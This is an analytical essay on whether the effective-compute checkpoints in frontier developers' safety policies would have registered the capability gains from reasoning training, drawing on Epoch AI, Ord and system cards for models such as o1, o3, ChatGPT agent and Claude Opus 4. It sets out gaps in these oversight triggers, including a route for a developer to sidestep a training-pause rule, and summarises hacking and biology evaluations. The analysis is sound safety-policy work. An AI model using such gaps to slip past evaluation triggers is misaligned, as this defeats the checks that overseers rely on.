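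R1 would have been a better-documented case, but DeepSeek had released too few comparable models to fit a curve. DeepSeek had also trained V3 to imitate the reasoning of an earlier R1-type model, so V3 was not a clean example of a model without reasoning training. The differences between V3 and R1 therefore probably understate the gains from reasoning training.

The gain varied widely from test to test. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet at its longest thinking setting, it was four times as large on mock AIME as on GPQA Diamond. Reasoning models scored more than five points higher on most of the tests that Epoch AI tracks, but showed essentially no improvement on about a tenth of them. Two of the smallest gains were on a creative writing test and GeoBench, in which a model guesses where someone took a photograph. For tasks like these, the compute-equivalent gain is about one, and it would be less than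 one if reasoning training made a model worse.

Ho and Berg suspected that reasoning training helps most where a computer can check the answer and less where images matter, but neither pattern is reliable. Reasoning models did better on one visual test. On AidanBench, which asks for many original answers to open questions, o1 beat GPT-4.5, a later OpenAI model that had no reasoning training but probably took more compute to train. Test designers also prefer questions with clear answers, which suit reasoning models, so standard tests probably exaggerate how broad the improvement was.

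### Better thinking or more of it?

Users can switch Claude 3.7 Sonnet's "extended thinking" on or off, which makes it possible to separate the effect of reasoning training from that of longer thinking. Ho and Berg compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking off, then compared the newer model with thinking off and on. Training and longer thinking contributed about equally, so if the total gain was tenfold, each accounted for a factor of about three.

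Ho and Berg acknowledged a flaw in the comparison. Even with extended thinking off, Claude 3.7 Sonnet generated two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor, so the share of the gain credited to training included some of the benefit of longer output. Ord corrected for this in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025), using the same data. He plotted the newer model's scores against the number of tokens it generated, drew a line through them, and read off the score at the older model's output length. The difference between that score and the older model's score is the improvement at equal length. The rest of the rise comes from generating up to 30 times as many tokens.

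| Test | Gain at equal length | Gain from longer thinking | Share from longer thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest level | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

Ord had data from only one pair of models, and he had to assume that Claude 3.7 Sonnet came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If Anthropic had also improved the model in other ways, reasoning training would have contributed less, which would strengthen his case. Scores cannot rise above 100 percent, so a straight line is the wrong shape near the top. A curve would give somewhat different shares, but Ord found that longer thinking still contributed more than half of the gain.

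Ord's arithmetic is sound, but the result depends on the order of the two changes. He first added the extra training while keeping the older model's output at its old length, and then let it write more. If the older model instead wrote 30 times as much before getting the extra training, Ord's graphs couldn't show how it would perform, because they have only one point for that model. If it would mostly ramble or repeat itself, then longer thinking and the extra training are each worth little without the other, and no percentage could divide the credit between them.

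Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), a reply to Ord, offers some support for this view. It argues that reinforcement learning lets models do tasks they could not do before, however long they thought, including many of METR's longer test tasks. Ord does not really dispute this. He wrote that making longer chains of thought useful may be reinforcement learning's "most important legacy", but he is concerned that the user still has to pay for the longer thinking every time.

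Ord's later comparisons also show that newer models score higher with the same number of tokens. OpenAI trained o3 with about ten times as much reinforcement learning as o1, and o3 needed about a third as many tokens to match o1's scores. GPT-5 needed about a third as many as o3, which Ord takes as a sign that OpenAI had again increased reinforcement learning tenfold. Ten times as much reinforcement learning therefore improves scores only about as much as letting a model generate three times as many tokens.

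Ryan Greenblatt makes a different objection in Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* (2026). A model writes more to complete a two-day programming job than a ten-minute one, just as a person would need more hours. Greenblatt would count the extra compute as inference scaling only if its cost rises as a fraction of what a person would charge for the same work. He suspected that most progress in 2025 came from models handling larger jobs at about the same fraction of human cost, with gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad a likely exception. The graphs in his essay use invented data to explain the distinction, so the essay gives a reason to measure costs differently but doesn't measure them. His objection also applies better to long programming projects than to AIME, where the problems stayed the same and the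 answers got longer.

Costs fall quickly too. To reach about 27 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million in December. GPT-5.2 costs more per token, so the total cost fell roughly threefold over those eight months. Epoch AI estimates that costs generally fall very roughly five- to tenfold a year, and *The Price of Progress* (2025), a study of historical prices, finds that the price of a given level of performance has fallen exponentially. At tenfold a year, a task that costs $50,000 when a model first manages it would cost $500 two years later. Epoch AI warns that small models trained to imitate larger ones do especially well on standard tests and are more brittle elsewhere, so the savings may be smaller in practice.

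Ord is probably right that the headline scores of the first reasoning models depended on long, expensive thinking. But the ability may not stay expensive, so a dangerous task that few people could afford to run at a model's release may become cheap within a year or two.

### Reinforcement learning's growing share

R1's 5 percent came from an early stage of this kind of training. In a January 2025 essay quoted by Epoch AI, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei wrote that every company was still spending little on it, and that raising spending from $0.1 million to $1 million was enough for "huge gains". He expected companies to increase their spending quickly to hundreds of millions of dollars and beyond.

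Other developers' published figures from this period vary widely. Nvidia used about 140,000 hours on H100 chips for the reinforcement learning of Llama-Nemotron Ultra. Epoch AI converts this to around 10^23 FLOP, under 1 percent of the compute used to train the model Nvidia started from. For Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning, the share was less than 0.01 percent. Both companies had first fine-tuned their models on reasoning generated by other developers' models, so these figures are weak evidence of how much compute it takes to reach a new level of ability first. The Chinese developer MiniMax trained MiniMax-M1 on 512 H800 chips for three weeks, at a cost of about $530,000 according to *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026). That is nearly twice what DeepSeek spent on R1.

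OpenAI increased the compute for reasoning training tenfold from o1 to o3 in about four months. This may have added little to the total training compute. In Ord's illustration, if reasoning training added 1 percent to the compute for pretraining o1, it would have added 10 percent for o3, so the total would have grown by less than a tenth. Nobody outside OpenAI knows the real percentages.

Scaling up reinforcement learning adds little to total training compute while it uses far less compute than pretraining, but this stops being true by the time the two are equal. A chart in xAI's July 2025 launch video for Grok 4 suggested that the company had already reached that point. From there, another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning multiplies total training compute by 5.5, because one part pretraining and one part reinforcement learning become one part and ten. In November 2025, Ord thought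 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were close behind. He expected perhaps one or two more jumps that would add little to total compute, and then "the end of the line".

Epoch AI agreed about the timing but was more optimistic about what would follow. In 2025 it had predicted that compute for reasoning training would catch up with total training compute within about a year and then grow at the same pace, roughly fourfold a year. In its 2026 reply to Ord, it added that his 10,000-fold figure comes from a few points on unlabeled graphs, and that OpenAI had little reason to use reinforcement learning efficiently while it took so little compute. In one study of smaller training runs, an improved algorithm gained more than twice as much from each tenfold increase in compute as the algorithm DeepSeek had used. Better training problems could also help. If so, the slope Ord measured reflects early methods,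 and later methods may gain more from added compute.

Even a temporary speedup in progress would have lasting effects. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that it completes with a 50% success rate. *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, a forum post, considers a case in which reasoning training makes horizons double every three and a half months for two years, before they return to the earlier pace of doubling every seven months. Horizons would end up about ten times as long as they would otherwise have been, equivalent to skipping about two years of ordinary progress.

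### GPT-4.5, GPT-5 and the pause in pretraining

While reinforcement learning grew, the largest pretraining runs stopped producing the best models. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released in early 2025, used about ten times as much pretraining compute as GPT-4. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, tmychow drew a scaling trend through Meta's eight Llama 3 models, which range from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, and found that GPT-4.5 scored as well as the trend predicted, or slightly better. But smaller models with better training after pretraining had become strong competitors. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI said he believed OpenAI had found GPT-4.5 worse at programming than Anthropic's smaller Claude model and had seen this as "a big disaster".

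OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. Each earlier generation of GPT had used about 100 times as much training compute as the one before, and continuing the pattern would have required around 10^27 FLOP. But according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), OpenAI very likely used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5. The exact figures for both models are uncertain.

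Epoch AI explains the decision with a hypothetical example in which GPT-4.5 cost $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to train further. If reasoning training is worth a tenfold increase in pretraining, then $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of reasoning training would give the same performance for about a ninth of the total cost. OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks that OpenAI lacked the time, the training problems and the compute for experiments, and that competition pushed it to release something sooner.

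Open models show how loosely size and ability could be related. *How to update if pre-training is dead*, a forum discussion, estimates that an updated R1 and Kimi K2, another Chinese model, each took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to pretrain. That would be 100 to 200 times less than GPT-4.5, although their more efficient design makes up for part of the difference.

These comparisons cover only the final training run. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's total spending on compute for research and training rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, so OpenAI probably used more compute to develop GPT-5 than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* lists experiments as the largest use of OpenAI's compute in 2024, ahead of both final training runs and serving customers.

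Epoch AI expected the pause to be short. Once reinforcement learning makes up a large part of training compute, a developer cannot keep multiplying it without much more total compute, and companies were building data centers that could supply it. In September 2025, Epoch therefore forecast that OpenAI would probably train GPT-6 with more compute than GPT-4.5, but warned that a shortage of good text or suitable training problems could prevent this. Outsiders cannot easily check this forecast because developers seldom publish their compute. Even if total compute grows, the increase could come from reinforcement learning while pretraining compute stays the same. The total also depends on whether it includes the compute for large models that write training material for smaller ones.

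## Would an effective-compute measure have registered the gains?

Epoch AI's central estimate of a tenfold gain from reasoning training exceeds every effective-compute checkpoint in the early policies, which were 2x for OpenAI, 4x for Anthropic and 6x for Google DeepMind. But whether a developer would have registered that gain depends on what it measures. OpenAI didn't define effective compute, Google DeepMind gave only a rough conversion to model size, and Anthropic defined it twice.

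### Anthropic's two definitions

Anthropic's 2023 definition of effective compute was, roughly, how much compute a developer would have needed for the same model if pretraining and fine-tuning methods had never improved. Reasoning training is an improvement in fine-tuning, broadly understood, so the whole gain counts under this definition.

Anthropic planned to measure effective compute by tracking capabilities, for example through "cross-entropy loss on a test set". The scaling-law studies used this measure of prediction error, and it works well for comparing pretraining runs. But reasoning training rewards correct answers rather than better text prediction, so a developer that relied on loss would miss a gain that its own definition of effective compute included. Anthropic could have tracked something else, but its policy named no other measure.

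A new version of Anthropic's policy took effect on October 15, 2024, about a month after OpenAI announced o1. It defined a K-fold increase in effective compute as "a performance improvement from a pretrained model on relevant task(s)" equal to what the baseline model would gain from K times the training compute. Anthropic planned to track this during pretraining, on a weighted mix of datasets from fields such as coding and science, which are much closer than text prediction to the dangers it worried about. But the measurement ends when pretraining ends, before any reasoning training begins.

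Anthropic knew about this gap. It left fine-tuning, prompting and scaffolding to a calendar trigger, which required full testing once six months' worth of such improvements had accumulated. Anthropic said it used calendar time because "we do not yet have a metric" that could estimate the improvements' effect more precisely, and it called the search for one an ongoing area of research. A footnote links to the survey by Davidson and colleagues, who had tried to express these improvements as amounts of training compute. Anthropic evidently didn't think such estimates were good enough to base a checkpoint on.

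The policy is somewhat inconsistent. Its main text applies the fourfold test to new and existing models and refers to "automated tests in risk-relevant domains", which a developer could run on a finished reasoning model. Only a footnote restricts the measure to pretrained models. Anthropic kept both passages in the version that took effect in May 2025, eight months after o1's release.

Anthropic also used effective compute to define when it would pause training. If a model needed stronger security that wasn't ready, Anthropic promised not to train another model with equal or greater effective compute, and it would check this by monitoring the new model during pretraining. A developer could follow that rule by pretraining a slightly weaker model, then use better reasoning training to make it surpass the restricted one.

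### One model, three meters

Suppose a developer gives a pretrained model reasoning training that adds, say, 5 percent to the operations used to train it and improves it as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining would. How large would the change be under different measures?

A raw count of operations gives 1.05x.

Pretraining loss gives about 1x, because the developer measures it on the pretrained model, which hasn't changed. Measuring the finished model's loss would hardly help. Even if reasoning training improved text prediction as efficiently as pretraining does, the 2020 scaling-law study implies that 5 percent more operations would lower the loss by only a quarter of a percent. The loss might well rise, since the model is no longer learning to imitate ordinary text.

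A task-based measure gives about 10x, by assumption. To get such a reading from real test scores, a developer has to know how much extra compute usually raises them. Davidson and colleagues worked through a case in mathematics. A model with about 200 times more training compute scored 72 percent where a smaller one scored 52, so a 200-fold increase was worth 20 points. The smaller model then gained 8 points from a better checker, which judged each step of a solution as well as the final answer. If scores rise evenly with the logarithm of compute, then:

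compute-equivalent gain = 200^(8/20) ≈ 8

| Measure | Reading | Passes 2x? | Passes 4x? | Passes 6x? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count of operations | 1.05x | no | no | no |
| Pretraining loss | about 1x | no | no | no |
| Task performance of the finished model | about 10x | yes | yes | yes |

Anthropic's 2024 definition would give 1x as well. It uses task performance, but the task performance of the pretrained model.

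Although reasoning training improves something other than loss, loss can register some later improvements. One technique in the survey lets a model look up passages similar to the one it is predicting, and on one text-prediction dataset this helped more than a 43-fold increase in training compute would have.

### The same test on real models

In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published figures that allow a similar comparison with real models. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released the company's record of pretraining loss and proposed text perplexity, the same quantity in another form, as a shared measure for the industry. The record covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same held-out code from OpenAI's codebase (Cotra and Denain, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, 2026).

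Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and the first author of the 2020 scaling-law study, replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan pointed out that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, and compared losses with scores on Anthropic's capability index, which combines results from many tests. The Japanese news site oaoage, in *Anthropic の研究* (2026), collected some of the figures:

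| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 clearly had the best loss of the four models, and o1's loss was no better than GPT-4o's. But o1 scored far higher than GPT-4o on the index, and both reasoning models scored well above GPT-4.5.

A rough calculation converts these figures into effective compute. OpenAI has not published the training compute of GPT-4o or GPT-4.5. If GPT-4.5 took ten times as much as GPT-4o, a tenfold increase added 10 points on the index, and o1's 15.5 points would correspond to a factor of about 35. If GPT-4.5 took only five times as much, the factor would be about 12. Both factors are larger than every step in the early policies. On the tenfold assumption, the difference in loss between GPT-4o and o3 corresponds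 to a factor of about 1.2.

I would not lean on the 35 or the 12, and neither index points nor loss need rise evenly with the logarithm of compute.

The scores also include the benefit of longer thinking, and Anthropic chose the tests. But an outside index shows a similar gap. Epoch AI scores GPT-4o at 128.8, and its *AI capabilities progress has sped up* puts o3 at 146.8. GPT-4o had improved on the original GPT-4 by less than three points in 14 months, and o3 added 18 points in the next 11 months.

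According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), OpenAI had privately tracked this loss measure since at least 2019, long before it published the figures. Nothing public shows whether OpenAI used the measure to decide when effective compute had doubled. If it did, o1 would not have triggered a test on that ground.

### A tenfold jump against a sixfold buffer

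A missed checkpoint matters less if the safety buffer is large enough to absorb the gain. Anthropic wanted a warning at one-sixth of the dangerous level of effective compute, which would leave a sixfold buffer. A sudden tenfold gain exceeds that buffer, but whether it makes a model dangerous depends on how far below the dangerous level the model started.

| Level before reasoning training | Level after a tenfold gain | Result |
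|---|---|---|
| below 0.1A | below A | still under the alarm line |
| 0.1A to 0.6A | A to 6A | the next test raises the alarm in time |
| 0.6A to A | 6A to 10A | the model is already dangerous when testers reach it |
| A to 4A, through growth since the last test | 10A to 40A | the model is far past the danger level |

The buffer fails only if the model starts above 0.6A. If a model is equally likely to be anywhere within a factor of ten below the alarm line (on a logarithmic scale), it has about a 22 percent chance of starting that high. The last row is a worse case, but it requires a model that was close to the line at its last test and has grown since without reaching the next compute checkpoint.

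Even then, the overshoot lasts only until the next test. Under the 2023 policy, the calendar trigger would force a test within three months. If reasoning training ended at a random point in the cycle, the average wait would be about six weeks. The six-month trigger of 2024 doubles both figures. OpenAI went from o1 to o3 in about four months, so a developer on a six-month calendar could fit two such jumps between tests. During the wait, the model would have safeguards meant for a weaker one, and staff might use it or a thief might steal it. There is little time for either if a test soon follows the jump, whether the calendar trigger forces it or the developer runs it for some other reason.

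Outsiders couldn't tell which row of the table described a real model. In June 2024, for example, Anthropic reported that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had not exceeded the preset warning levels, but didn't report how far below them the model was in effective compute.

The calculation also assumes that the tenfold gain, which Epoch AI estimated from mathematics and science questions, applies to the dangerous ability. If reasoning training improved a model's mathematics as much as a tenfold increase in compute would, but hardly improved its ability to plan laboratory work, most of the buffer against biological weapons would remain.

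### Why a model has no single effective compute

The compute-equivalent gain from one technique can differ greatly between tests, even within a single subject. Minerva is Google's PaLM model with further training on scientific and mathematical text. Davidson and colleagues estimated how much more training compute PaLM would have needed to match Minerva on four tests. They also estimated the gain when Minerva answered each question many times and submitted its most common answer.

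| | MATH (competition problems) | OCWCourses (university problems) | GSM8k (school word problems) | MMLU-STEM (multiple choice) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Further training | 1,700x | 67x | 5x | 5x |
| Further training and majority vote | 1,200,000x | 2,400x | 6x | 12x |

Davidson and colleagues considered some of these numbers implausibly high and took them as a sign that their simple curve did not fit. But the problem is partly built into the measure, which gives huge numbers for tests where extra pretraining barely helps. Suppose a technique adds 10 points to a model's score on each of two tests. If ten times more training compute adds 20 points on the first test, the technique is worth a factor of about 3 there. If the same increase in compute adds only 2 points on the second test, the technique is worth a factor of 100,000.

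A developer could combine the tests, as Anthropic planned to do with its weighted mix of datasets, but the result would depend on the weights. Suppose reasoning training gives a tenfold gain on half of the mix and no gain on the other half. The average on a logarithmic scale is about 3.2x, short of a fourfold checkpoint. The fields with a tenfold gain would need just over 60 percent of the weight for the average to reach the checkpoint. A model could therefore become far more dangerous in one field without triggering a test.

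Something similar may have happened with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which came out three months before o1. Anthropic's *Claude 3.5 Sonnet Model Card Addendum* reports that it solved 64 percent of the problems in an internal programming test, compared with 38 percent for Claude 3 Opus, the company's previous best model. The test required a model to find its way around a real codebase and fix a bug or add a feature. The score on graduate-level science questions rose less, from 50 to 59 percent. Anthropic concluded that the model did not reach the fourfold threshold. That may be correct for its abilities as a whole, and Epoch AI's index also shows a modest gain, from 126.5 to 130, but a measure of programming alone might have put the model over the threshold.

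A developer could avoid the averaging problem by keeping a separate measure for each danger and testing whenever any measure rises fourfold. Each measure would be based on fewer questions, though, so chance would cause more false alarms.

### How long may the model think?

A task-based reading also depends on how much inference compute the developer allows. By Epoch AI's estimates, Claude 3.7 Sonnet would show a gain of about 3x with extended thinking off, which passes OpenAI's step but not Anthropic's or Google DeepMind's. With extended thinking on, the same parameters would show a gain of about 10x, which passes all three.

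Repeated attempts can change an effective-compute estimate even more. Davidson and colleagues cite AlphaCode, a Google DeepMind system that generates many programs and selects a few to submit. A 300-million-parameter version that generated a million programs per problem did better than a 9-billion-parameter version that generated a thousand, even though the larger version took about 100 times more compute to train. The effect also depends on the task. Minerva's majority vote multiplied the estimated gain about 700 times on MATH and hardly at all on GSM8k.

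None of Anthropic's definitions specifies an inference budget. The budget affects the baseline as well as the new model's results, because the older models that set the baseline might also improve with more attempts. A developer could fix one budget for every model, but a low budget would hide what a determined user could achieve, and a high one might not help a model that cannot make good use of long reasoning.

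Pretraining loss has none of these difficulties, because the model reads a fixed text once and the result doesn't depend on how long it may think. Lorica, in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026), notes that loss has remained a useful measure of progress while many standard tests have become obsolete. Loss is a more stable measure than any set of tasks, but it cannot detect the gains from longer thinking, which were the most important improvement in 2024.

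### Would a task-based measure have worked?

The best defense of effective compute is that developers could have applied it to finished models in the areas they worried about. Anthropic's main text in 2024 already described roughly this. Epoch AI estimated o1's gain on GPQA Diamond at about ninefold, which is so far above the threshold that developers would have detected it with any reasonable choice of checkpoint, even if the conversion was inaccurate.

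Smaller gains are harder to judge. Kaplan's figures include three versions of Claude Sonnet with nearly the same pretraining loss. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 130 on the index, its October 2024 update (often called 3.6) scored 133, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 140. If 10 points are worth a factor of ten, the gain from 3.6 to 3.7 was fivefold and would have triggered a test at 4x. If 10 points are worth a factor of five, the gain was only about threefold and would not have. A checkpoint has to be clear in cases like this, but the conversion is uncertain enough to change whether a test is required.

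A task-based measure of the finished model also lacks much of what made compute attractive. A developer can plan a training run's compute in advance and forecast its loss from smaller runs, but it cannot test the finished model until the model exists. By then, the developer might as well look at the test results directly. Automated tests are still useful because they take little time and labor, while the full assessment in Anthropic's 2024 policy involved expert work on elicitation and possible attacks and was supposed to take about a month. A developer can use the quick tests to decide when to begin the full assessment, whether or not anyone converts their scores into compute.

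There is little evidence that developers used such a measure at the time. The public record seems to contain no figure for a reasoning model's effective compute at release. The statement about Claude 3.5 Sonnet gives a conclusion but no number or method, and that model had no reasoning training. Anthropic still ran safety tests on it, explaining that regular testing before release was important even when its policy did not require it.

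Numerical readings appeared only in 2026, in index points instead of multiples of compute. *Over eight months of progress in two*, a forum analysis, examines the scores that Anthropic published for Claude Mythos Preview and earlier models. It estimates from a graph that Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 153 in February and Mythos Preview about 161 in April, a gain that had previously taken around six months. Anthropic estimated that progress had accelerated by a factor of 1.9 to 4.3, depending on which model it chose as the start of the new trend.

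## Which reasoning models were tested, and what prompted the tests?

OpenAI and Anthropic tested their reasoning models for dangerous capabilities before releasing them, regardless of what the companies' compute measures showed. The evidence comes mostly from system cards, the reports that developers publish about a model's training and safety tests, usually on the day of release. In these reports, developers mostly present results and explain only briefly, if at all, why they tested when they did. When they give a reason, it is a planned release rather than a rise in effective compute.

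| Model | Date of report | Level assigned | Stated reason for testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | December 5, 2024 | Medium for weapons and persuasion, Low for hacking and autonomy | none; tests during development and before launch |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 24, 2025 | AI Safety Level 2 | release |
| Deep research | February 25, 2025 | Medium in all four areas | launch, then a wider launch |
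| o3 | April 16, 2025 | below High in all three areas | none; tests during training and on launch candidates |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 22, 2025 | AI Safety Level 3, as a precaution | release |
| ChatGPT agent | July 17, 2025 | High for biology and chemistry, as a precaution | none, but the rating applies to "this launch" |
| Astra | August 7, 2026 | Critical for hacking not ruled out | none |

### From o1 to deep research

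Outside testers got access to versions of o1-preview in early August 2024, more than a month before its launch, and to versions of the full o1 in October. In the o1 system card, OpenAI (2024) wrote that it ran its own dangerous-capability tests throughout training and development, with a final sweep before launch. It did not explain how many rounds it ran or how it chose their dates. Its framework listed a doubling of effective compute and a "major algorithmic breakthrough" as reasons to test, but OpenAI did not connect the o1 tests to either.

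An internal OpenAI advisory group rated o1 Medium for persuasion and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and Low for hacking and autonomy. In biology, Medium meant that a model could help experts plan how to reproduce a known threat, and High meant that it could meaningfully help novices create one. OpenAI said the weapons rating had only recently risen to Medium, and o1-preview had received the same ratings in September, so the first reasoning models apparently led to a higher risk rating.

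OpenAI tested o1 on biology using a version without the usual safety training. Specialists compared its answers on how people create biological threats with answers from human experts, and judged o1 more accurate 75 percent of the time. Six biologists who used o1 for a week all found that it helped them beyond what the internet offered. OpenAI argued that novices would still lack the laboratory skills to use such answers.

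The hacking tests were "capture the flag" challenges, in which the model must find a secret string hidden in a deliberately vulnerable computer system. With 12 attempts at each, o1 solved 13 percent of the professional-level challenges. It did slightly worse than o1-preview, and OpenAI attributed the difference mainly to o1-preview being better at following instructions.

Within three months, OpenAI rated deep research Medium for hacking, the first of its models to reach that level. Deep research is a product that searches the web and writes reports, and it runs on an early version of o3. According to OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025), it solved 47 percent of the professional-level challenges and 55 percent of the college-level ones without access to the web, while o1 had solved only 13 percent of each. OpenAI had changed a few of the challenges since testing o1, but too few to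 explain a difference this large.

The scores were higher still with web access, at 70 and 91 percent, but deep research had often found published solutions. After OpenAI removed those attempts, web access made no clear difference.

This is the best example in the record of a risk level rising without any signal from pretraining, because o1 and o3 have almost the same pretraining loss. The launch prompted the tests. OpenAI tested the model before offering it to subscribers on its most expensive plan, then ran more tests before offering it to other users.

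Deep research was also rated Medium for autonomy. OpenAI had rated o1 Low in that category, but had already given a Medium to o3-mini, a smaller reasoning model. Deep research's biology rating stayed at Medium, but OpenAI warned that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices and that it expected them to cross the High threshold soon.

### From the cusp to High

By April 2025, OpenAI had revised its framework to track three areas: biology and chemistry, hacking, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI (2025) judged o3 to be below the High threshold in all three. It had tested intermediate versions and launch candidates throughout training, but again did not name any event that determined when it ran the tests.

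OpenAI's o3 scored 59 percent on the professional hacking challenges. OpenAI also built a more realistic test, in which the model had to move through a simulated company network and steal data. Neither o3 nor the smaller o4-mini could do this alone or with a rough plan, but both usually succeeded when given partly written attack code. OpenAI concluded that neither model posed a high risk of carrying out attacks on its own.

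METR estimated that o3 had a 50 percent chance of completing tasks that take a person about an hour and a half. These tasks were longer than METR had projected from earlier trends. A company that scheduled its tests by the same trends would have expected this level of ability later than it came.

The High rating in biology came in July with ChatGPT agent, which can research the web, operate a browser and run programs. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) states that the company had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI applied the High safeguards anyway because earlier models had been very close to the threshold and this one was slightly more capable. It reasoned that "each recent increase in capability may appear minor" but that together these increases could take a model past the threshold.

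A rule triggered only by one large jump would miss a series like this. The breakthrough clause in OpenAI's first framework had the same weakness, but OpenAI avoided the problem by comparing the total with a fixed threshold.

There was some evidence of improvement, but not much. SecureBio, which works on biological risks, tested the agent on ten very hard questions that required a thorough literature search. The agent got four right, while o3 had averaged 1.5. But SecureBio had picked questions that o3 usually got wrong, so the results exaggerate the difference. On hacking, the agent performed about as well as o3 and stayed below the High threshold. OpenAI later took the same precaution in biology with the reasoning version of GPT-5.

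### How Anthropic reached level 3

Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, its first model with an extended thinking mode, on February 24, 2025. In its account of the release decision, the *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card* mentions neither the fourfold checkpoint nor the six-month trigger in Anthropic's policy at the time. It states that the policy requires comprehensive safety tests before Anthropic releases a frontier model. In practice, the company seems to have come to treat the release itself as the trigger for testing.

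Anthropic changed its method for this model and tested six snapshots from different points in training, both with and without extended thinking where possible. They were an early snapshot with little fine-tuning, two without safety training, two release candidates and the final version. Anthropic did this partly to adapt its tests to extended thinking before it urgently needed the results. Some snapshots did best on weapons questions and others on hacking or autonomy, so testing only one would probably have underestimated the model in some area. Anthropic therefore gave its decision-makers the highest score that any snapshot achieved in each area.

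The results were harder to interpret than usual, and the teams that ran and reviewed the tests exchanged several rounds of criticism before agreeing on a report. Anthropic concluded that the model was far enough below the next threshold to stay at AI Safety Level 2. But people who used the model in trials had done somewhat better on harmless tasks that stand in for weapons work, and Anthropic saw a "substantial probability" that its next model would need level 3.

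The threshold was the ability to "significantly assist individuals or groups with basic STEM backgrounds" in obtaining, making or using weapons of mass destruction. After the February launch, Anthropic decided to have level 3 protections ready for its next most advanced model, whether or not tests showed that the model needed them, because it wanted practice with the protections before they became essential. It also paid outside researchers to attack its new filters on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so that it could fix weaknesses before a more dangerous model needed the filters.

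Claude Opus 4, released on May 22, 2025, was the first model released under AI Safety Level 3 protections. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reported that Opus 4 was clearly better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet at some of the stand-in tasks. It did better on tasks about acquiring viruses and behaved more worryingly when experts probed it, and some outside testers found it different in kind from any model they had tried before. Claude Sonnet 4, released the same day, had improved less and stayed at level 2.

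Level 3 has two parts. The first is a set of language models that read users' messages and Claude's answers and block a narrow range of dangerous material, at first only about biological weapons. The second is security against theft of the model's weights, including limits on how fast data can leave Anthropic's systems and a rule that two people must approve sensitive access. Anthropic had to meet this security standard by the launch. Eight days earlier, it amended its policy so that level 3 security no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders. Anthropic called this a minor revision, but the change made the standard easier to meet.

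Anthropic described the activation as precautionary, since it had not established that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold and might return the model to level 2 if it had not. That description is a little generous, because Anthropic explained in its announcement that the policy also applies the higher level when the company has not yet shown that a model is sufficiently far below the threshold. Anthropic could not show that for Opus 4 after seeing the results, so releasing the model at level 2 would have broken its own rule.

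In the launch announcement, Anthropic described the tests of Opus 4 as a way to assess models "before releasing them".

The 2023 policy set a sixfold buffer in effective compute to allow time to prepare. Anthropic had about three months between the two releases, and OpenAI had almost five between its warning about biology and the launch of ChatGPT agent. Both companies got their warning by comparing test results for successive models, without needing to convert anything into compute. This worked because the models approached the threshold in fairly small steps, and a single large step would have left less time.

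### Late reports, early versions and weak elicitation

OpenAI published the deep research card on February 25, about three weeks after the product first launched. OpenAI had tested the model before the launch, so the delay affected only what outsiders could check.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro drew more criticism. Google released an experimental version of this reasoning model on March 25, 2025, and published a model card, its equivalent of a system card, about three weeks later. Google said that it had tested the model before release and that a card would normally follow once a model was no longer experimental, but the public could already use this one. In a later technical report, Google disclosed that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the early-warning level for one of its hacking thresholds, though not the critical level itself, a result that outsiders would want to see on the day of release.

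Testers also often evaluated a version other than the one released to the public. METR evaluated an earlier version of o1, and OpenAI's own results for o1 come from a "near-final" model. For o3, OpenAI wrote that outside assessors received both early versions and launch candidates, but its summary of METR's work refers only to earlier versions. Anthropic ran its trials with human participants on a snapshot of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and did not repeat them on the final model. It checked that the final model's automated scores fell within the snapshot's range, which is a sensible substitute if the automated tests measure the same abilities as the trials.

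SecureBio was testing ChatGPT agent through the ordinary ChatGPT interface when the product seemed to change. The agent began to answer after a single step of about 15 seconds instead of a long chain of searching and reasoning, and its scores on two sets of questions fell below those of o3. Those scores are weak evidence of what the agent could do when it was working properly.

These differences matter more for reasoning models than they did for GPT-4, because much of a reasoning model's improvement may come in the weeks between an early snapshot and the final version.

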